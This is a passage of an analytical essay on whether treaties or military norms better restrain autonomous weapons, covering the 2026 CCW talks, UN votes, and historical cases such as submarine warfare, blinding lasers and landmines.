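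This is close to Huntington's view and Feaver's, and many people who dislike the administration accept it. Horowitz writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, co-written with Nguyen, that experts from both parties have long argued for keeping humans responsible through a chain of command. The argument that a company shouldn't be able to veto a lawful policy also applies to officers.

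The other part of the case is that people die when approval is slow. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a small base in Jordan. Unidentified drones have since flown over bases in the United States, some in coordinated groups. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reported that Adam Scher, the counter-drone task force's spokesman, defended the September memo for "treating administrative delay as risk." A four-month wait for approval can leave a base undefended for that long, and nobody blames the official responsible for the delay.

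That complaint about how bureaucracies treat risk is fair, especially for defenses against drones, where waiting is obviously dangerous and the weapon mostly threatens machines. It is weaker for a weapon that attacks people, because fielding one too quickly can also kill people. Army units trusted Patriot's automatic mode years before the shootdowns of 2003, and more skeptical testing might have saved three allied airmen.

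The argument from accountability also has a gap, because a commander can fairly answer for an autonomous weapon only if competent testers have measured how it fails and independent lawyers have advised on the law. Hegseth has cut the testing staff and dismissed the top military lawyers while making commanders more clearly responsible. Horowitz raises a doubt about the top of the chain of command, writing that human accountability works only if "the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances."

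No leader is publicly known to have ordered an American officer to let a machine choose human targets, so no refusal is known either. The first commander of Autonomous Warfare Command may be the next officer who has to take a position on the record. The Pentagon plans to send Trump a name for the post by January 7, 2027. The nominee will need the Senate's approval, and senators routinely ask nominees to promise their honest opinion even when it differs from the administration's. A senator could ask the nominee the question that Senator Peters asked General Selva in 2017.

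## Do treaties hold longer than military norms?

A nominee's promise to the Senate lasts only as long as the appointment, which a president can end by replacing the officer. People who want a treaty on autonomous weapons hope it would last longer. No such treaty exists yet, but governments have made treaties on submarines, poison gas, lasers and landmines. Officers also had norms about those weapons, so these older cases give some idea of whether treaties or norms last longer.

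### The expert group's text

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts had a mandate to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The mandate left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

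The group's working definition is close to the Pentagon's. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross reviewed the next draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). That draft required human judgment and control and set out practical measures for exercising them. It prohibited using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also called for realistic testing and predictable, reliable target selection.

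Directive 3000.09 has rules on testing and predictability similar to the draft's, and neither text reserves decisions to kill people for humans. The ICRC proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. It also wanted to limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries troops in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon finds it. Earlier drafts had limited targets in this way, but the negotiators removed the limit.

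The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, its chair told a preparatory meeting transcribed by the United Nations (2026). Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Türkiye's delegate then said, in remarks also transcribed by the United Nations, that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Governments could agree on the text partly because each could still interpret it as changing nothing.

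### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's members met again for a review conference from November 16 to 21, 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move toward a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions," according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). At the start of the week, a majority favored negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this proposal was scaled back.

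| Stage | What the delegates would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
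| Saturday, about 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Delegates said informally that its negotiators had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold, who favors a treaty, also blames the United States, which had also worked to weaken earlier versions. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

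The expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write its instrument. Governments will decide only after that whether it should bind them. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

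### Which military powers are in

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions bind nobody, but they show where governments stand.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia | China | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
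| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained | Against |

In 2026, 163 states voted for the UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The total has hardly changed since 2024. The main difference is that the United States joined the opposition while Directive 3000.09 remained unchanged.

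India, which also invests heavily in military AI, voted against the first resolution and abstained on the second (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Ukraine abstained in 2024, as did Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Those last four, all neighbors of Russia, have since left the landmine treaty. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that nobody can switch off once they start, which would exclude most of what armies want to buy.

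Britain and France did not oppose the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, but they voted against a separate one about AI in nuclear command systems, as did the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea. That resolution demanded that people keep control of such systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Britain, France and the United States had each already declared that a human would keep that control. Some governments keep a norm but refuse to let other countries hold them to it, so a vote against a resolution is poor evidence that a government rejects the norm in it.

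At the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. A treaty among these countries is quite possible, but it would leave out most of the armed forces closest to fielding autonomous weapons on a large scale.

### Legro's test: submarines, bombers and gas

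In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) and the article *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro asked whether international rules or the services' own cultures better explain restraint in war. He used "culture" in much the same sense as Hull.

Legro chose three means of warfare that governments had tried to restrict between the world wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities, and poison gas. Britain and Germany were both able to use all three in the Second World War. The war and the leaders were the same in each case, so they could not explain why restraint lasted in one and collapsed in another.

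He then rated each international rule by how specific it was, how long it had stood up to challenge, and how widely governments accepted it. If rules restrain armed forces, the strongest rule should have lasted longest. Separately, he used prewar plans, manuals and exercises to judge whether each service's preferred way of fighting depended on the forbidden means. If culture drives conduct, a service should have broken the rules that hindered its preferred way of fighting and kept the others.

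| Means | Rule by 1939 | The services' preferences | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Specific treaty that more than forty states had accepted | The German submarine arm planned to attack trade; the Royal Navy saw submarines as helpers of its battle fleet | Germany dropped the limits in stages during the first year; Britain held back longer |
| Bombing cities | Draft rules that never became law | The Royal Air Force believed in striking the enemy's homeland; the German air force trained mainly to support armies | Britain opened the campaign against industry in German cities in May 1940 |
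| Poison gas | The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use | Both armies thought of gas as a nuisance that slowed their own troops | Neither used it in battle against the other |

The rule on submarines was the clearest of the three and one of the first to fail. Legro concluded that the services' cultures explained the pattern better than the strength of the rules did. He thought rules had some value, but that their effect depended on the organization that had to follow them. The restraint on gas covered only battle, and the German state murdered people with gas in its camps during the same years.

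People who hope for military restraint often cite this result, but it only partly supports them. Culture predicted how the services would behave, but in two of the three cases it pushed a service to escalate. Admiral Karl Dönitz's German submarine force was a cohesive body of professionals devoted to sinking merchant ships. A new American command whose purpose is autonomous warfare could develop a similar culture.

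### Objections to Legro

Geography may explain the submarine case as well as culture does. Britain depended on imported food and fuel, so it was better off if neither side attacked merchant ships with submarines, and Germany had few merchant ships at sea for British submarines to attack. The Royal Navy may have disliked this kind of war because Britain stood to lose from it, in which case its culture reflected the national interest and was not a separate cause.

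Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why Germany and the Allies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Each side had stocks of gas and bombers that could reach the other's cities. Germany had also developed nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers wrongly assumed that the Allies had them too. This is a strong objection to the cultural explanation, but it does not rule out a role for culture, because armies that valued gas would have trained more with it and pressed harder to use it.

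The bombing case depends on which attack counts as the first. German aircraft had struck Warsaw in 1939, and they destroyed the center of Rotterdam the day before the first British raid on the Ruhr. Legro treats those attacks as support for advancing armies, which fits what the German air force trained for, though the distinction would have meant little to the people being bombed.

The test also compares law with culture as if the two were independent. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), traced how treaties and public revulsion had marked gas as illegitimate for decades before the war. Officers of the 1930s may therefore have had less reason to build a career or a doctrine around a weapon that their governments had renounced. If so, earlier treaties produced part of the restraint that Legro credits to the armies, and his comparison understates the effect of law.

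Legro's evidence also comes largely from two countries in one war. It is good evidence that a treaty will fail if a service has planned its war around breaking it, but much weaker evidence that military culture is dependable by itself.

### Pearl Harbor and the order to sink on sight

The American decision on submarines tested both a treaty and a tradition. The United States had entered the First World War largely because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning, which President Woodrow Wilson called warfare against mankind. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the country agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. The parties set no end date for this rule and no way to withdraw from it.

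Less than five hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began on December 7, 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered the fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." He did not wait for evidence of how Japanese submarines were treating merchant crews.

The order came so quickly because the Navy had already decided on it. Joel Ira Holwitt, a submarine officer and historian, reconstructed the decision in *"Execute Against Japan"* (2009). Earlier in 1941, officers at the Naval War College had argued for war zones in which submarines could attack freely. The General Board, a panel of senior admirals, objected that this went against American policy and international law. The planners around Stark adopted the idea anyway, and in late November Stark warned the admiral commanding in the Philippines to expect such an order. Holwitt concludes that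 the admirals probably made the decision without formal approval from civilian leaders.

The planners knew the law and the tradition. They also saw that Japan depended on shipping for its oil, rice and iron, and that submarines were the weapon that could reach those ships. By 1945 American submarines had sunk more than 1,100 Japanese merchant vessels.

This case is awkward for Legro's theory, at least in its simplest form. The US Navy, like the Royal Navy, had expected its submarines to scout for the battle fleet and attack warships, and it had trained their captains to be careful. Clay Blair's history *Silent Victory* (1975) estimates that the Navy relieved about 30 percent of the captains in 1942 for poor results or ill health. More aggressive officers took over, and a culture that had taken two decades to form was gone after about a year of war.

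In this case, a few planners canceled a professional norm by writing another order, and almost nobody in the service objected in public, even though such norms are supposed to be hard to cancel because they have no text. The service had followed the norm in peacetime, when doing so required no sacrifice.

The treaty still had some effect after the war. The Nuremberg tribunal relied on it to find that Dönitz had broken the rules on submarine warfare, but did not add to his sentence on that ground because the Allies had broken the same rules. In May 1940 Britain had ordered its submarines to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, and Admiral Chester Nimitz testified in writing that American submarines had done the same in the Pacific from the first day of the war there.

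### The ban on blinding lasers

In 1995 the members of the CCW, the convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the unaided eye, before any army had fought with them. States had done something comparable in 1868, when they renounced small exploding bullets.

American policy had been the opposite for years. In 1988 the Army's lawyers advised that using a laser to blind enemy soldiers would be lawful, because the law allows soldiers to kill the same people. The Army was developing the Laser Countermeasure System, which a soldier could mount on a rifle, and a Chinese company was offering foreign buyers a portable laser that could injure eyes at long range.

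Sweden and the Red Cross had been pressing for a ban on blinding laser weapons since the 1980s. The Red Cross brought together eye doctors, lawyers and military officers. Louise Doswald-Beck, one of its lawyers, described the campaign in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Without a ban, armies would have to care for large numbers of blinded veterans, and cheap lasers in enemy hands would threaten pilots above all. Many soldiers also found deliberately blinding people repellent.

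In September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind permanently. The Pentagon canceled its rifle-mounted laser system in October, as diplomats in Vienna were finishing the protocol. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 2009, but the policy held in the meantime, which suggests that the department's own preference restrained the United States more than the legal obligation did. China and Russia joined the protocol in the late 1990s, which gave American officers a promise from both countries that they could cite. No army is known to have used a laser designed to blind permanently in battle since.

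Law and military distaste reinforced each other in the case of blinding lasers, but conditions favored a ban. The weapon had no powerful supporters in any service, and no one's career depended on its budget. Armies also gave up little, because the protocol still allows lasers that measure range, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle, even if they sometimes damage eyes by accident.

Autonomous weapons have few of these advantages. Pentagon leaders want a large budget and a dedicated command for them. The protocol on lasers also depends on what a device is designed to do, which an engineer can usually establish by examining it, but a loitering munition's autonomy can depend on a setting.

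### Landmines: a treaty that states left

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, is the main precedent for a treaty without the great powers. When a CCW conference in 1995 and 1996 produced only restrictions on mines, Canada invited governments to write a complete ban outside the CCW, and they finished in about a year. The convention forbids its parties to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

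Reuters reported after the November conference that some observers and former military officials now want the same approach for autonomous weapons. Countries that want a strict rule could then adopt one soon, and Russia could not veto it. The landmine treaty's recent history shows the drawback.

In March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland followed in April. Its chief of defense, General Janne Jaakkola, had publicly raised the question of mines the previous autumn, after watching how Russia used them in Ukraine. The convention lets a state leave six months after it gives notice. The three Baltic states were out by the end of December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. While these withdrawals were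 under way, the General Assembly voted for the treaty by 159 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

These withdrawals were lawful and made in peacetime. A state at war cannot leave this way, because its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, a step the text doesn't provide for. It had already accepted American anti-personnel mines in 2024, while still a party.

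The United States never joined, so its presidents and secretaries could change the rule themselves, and they did so repeatedly.

| Year | American policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton aims to join the treaty by 2006 if the military finds alternatives |
| 2004 | Bush drops that aim but gives up mines that stay live indefinitely |
| 2014 | Obama bars their use outside the Korean Peninsula |
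| 2020 | Trump lets commanders elsewhere use mines that destroy or deactivate themselves |
| 2022 | Biden restores Obama's limit |
| 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Hegseth reverses Biden's limit in a December memo, the Washington Post reported |

American military practice changed much less. Troops have not laid antipersonnel mines in large numbers since the 1991 Gulf War, and the only later recorded use is a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. Officers had practical reasons to avoid them. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that some commanders in the Gulf had been reluctant to use mines, because those that failed to destroy themselves could kill Americans and slow their advance. In 1996 fifteen retired senior officers, including General Norman Schwarzkopf, urged President Clinton in an open letter to support a ban, but the serving Joint Chiefs wanted to keep mines for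 Korea.

A military habit therefore outlasted six changes of policy, which is the best evidence in this section that norms can last. But the habit was easy to keep, because American forces spent those decades attacking, patrolling or flying, and minefields mostly help an army defend a fixed line. Finland, which has a 1,300-kilometer border with Russia, joined the mine ban treaty only in 2012, and its officers had never been enthusiastic about the ban. For about thirteen years, the treaty held them to a rule that their own judgment did not support.

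### Reciprocity and the need to see a breach

The political scientist James Morrow studied compliance in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and later in *Order within Anarchy* (2014). Both cover the wars between states from the start of the twentieth century to 1991. For each pair of enemies, he recorded how well each side kept the rules toward the other on separate issues, such as gas, prisoners, the bombing of cities and the treatment of civilians. Britain's treatment of German prisoners might be one observation, and Germany's treatment of British prisoners another.

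Reciprocity was the strongest pattern Morrow found. Each side tended to follow or break the rules as its enemy did, and the link was stronger when both had ratified the treaty. Ratification was also associated with better conduct by democracies, but it did little to predict the conduct of other governments. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians.

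That ranking fits his explanation. Leaders decide centrally whether to use gas, and its victims make its use obvious. By contrast, thousands of individual soldiers decide whether to shoot a prisoner, often with no witness, and each side can dismiss the other's crimes as the acts of a few men or suspect that they are policy.

*Covenants without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) found that states that had ratified the treaties protecting civilians were no less likely to kill them deliberately in war. States may also ratify mainly the rules they already intend to follow. Morrow's evidence on reciprocity is better supported than any claim that signing a treaty improves conduct by itself.

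The race game described earlier can show why visibility matters so much. Suppose the war has many phases. In each phase, each side gets 3 if both keep human approval, while a side that secretly delegates gets 4. If the enemy notices, it delegates too, and each side gets 2 from then on. Let w be the chance that the war continues into another phase, and d the chance that the enemy notices a breach in any one phase.

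Keeping the rule throughout is worth 3 ÷ (1 − w). Cheating is worth C, where C = 4 + w[d × 2 ÷ (1 − w) + (1 − d)C]. Solving for C and comparing the two, keeping the rule is at least as good when

w × d ≥ 1 − w.

The risk of discovery deters a breach only if the chance that the war goes on and the enemy has noticed is at least as large as the chance that the war ends. If w, the chance that the war continues after each phase, is 0.9, an 11 percent chance of discovery in each phase is enough. If w is 0.6, the chance of discovery must be 67 percent. If both sides expect a short war, with w below one half, even certain discovery won't deter them.

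The chance of detecting a violation, d, is close to 1 for gas and almost as high for sinking a liner. For an autonomous weapon d may be very low, because a strike leaves the same crater whether a person or software chose the target. Ukrainian investigators could trace the Zaporizhzhia strike to software because the drone's computer was unencrypted. An army that encrypted its drones would leave its enemy much less evidence. The targeting records in the Senate committee's draft would not help, because the enemy would never see them.

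### Norms and treaties on five points

| Question | Professional norm | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who can undo it? | Senior officers, by changing plans and promotions | Each government for itself |
| How fast? | Hours, if planners have prepared; otherwise years | Six months for the landmine ban; a year for the CCW |
| Does it reach rivals? | No | Only rivals that join |
| Can others see a breach? | Seldom, since nothing defines one | Often for gas; rarely for autonomy |
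| Does it hold in war? | As long as it suits the way the service wants to fight | As long as the enemy keeps it, on most issues |

On the first two points the norm is weaker than its reputation, since the events of 1941 show that a small group of planners can abandon it in an afternoon. A treaty at least gives warning. Poland's neighbors and citizens had six months between its notice of withdrawal from the mine ban treaty and the day it could legally lay mines. An autonomous-weapons protocol under the CCW would presumably carry that convention's exit terms, which require a year's notice and keep a state at war bound until the fighting ends.

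Treaties have their greatest advantage over norms between rivals. American officers can't enforce a norm on Russian ones, and each side can barely see what the other's officers believe. A treaty gives both a common text, and Morrow's results suggest that a shared obligation makes each side respond more to the other's conduct. This advantage disappears if the rival doesn't join. Russia never joined the landmine ban, and the states that left it all border Russia or its ally Belarus.

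Neither treaties nor military norms make a breach easy to see when it is a line of software. Neither has a good record in long wars between strong enemies, except on gas, where law, fear of retaliation and the armies' own dislike of the weapon all discouraged its use.

### Rivals or partners

Norms and treaties can undermine each other. A government that dislikes a treaty can cite its officers' good habits as proof that it needs no law. The United States argues roughly this in Geneva when it defends voluntary norms, but the argument is less persuasive while it is cutting its military's testers and lawyers at home. A weak treaty could also undermine good norms. If governments agree that setting limits before launch counts as human control, an officer who insists on approving each target will be doing more than the law requires, and a superior can say so. Scharre's team also did more than the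 law required when it spared the girl in Afghanistan.

Treaties and military norms mostly depend on each other, though. Soldiers learn treaty rules through manuals, exercises and the lawyers on a commander's staff, so a treaty fails if the service doesn't want to teach it. The submarine rules were in force in 1941, but the American admirals responsible for carrying them out broke them. Norms need treaties to define a breach and give officers some reason to expect the enemy to comply, which officers can't do on their own. The senior officers Lushenko surveyed seemed to sense this, since they trusted AI systems under international regulation more than unregulated ones.

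The ban on blinding lasers had both a treaty and a military norm behind it, and it has lasted. American restraint on mines rested on military habit without a treaty, and it lasted through decades when there was little need for mines. Finland gave up mines under a treaty that its officers never much liked, and that restraint ended after Russia invaded Ukraine. The rules limiting submarine attacks on merchant ships had a treaty and a tradition, but officers were less attached to both than they seemed, and one good military reason was enough to end the rules.

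The distaste for letting machines choose human targets is probably closer to the submarine tradition than to the laser case, because officers voice it readily in peacetime, the weapon promises a large advantage, and planners are already preparing to use it. A treaty would help more if it included Russia and the United States, but those two governments have just spent a week preventing negotiations on one. The states that want a treaty can go ahead without them, as Canada did over landmines. Their officers would then have to follow a rule that the armed forces across the border did not, as Poland's did for thirteen years before it left the landmine treaty.
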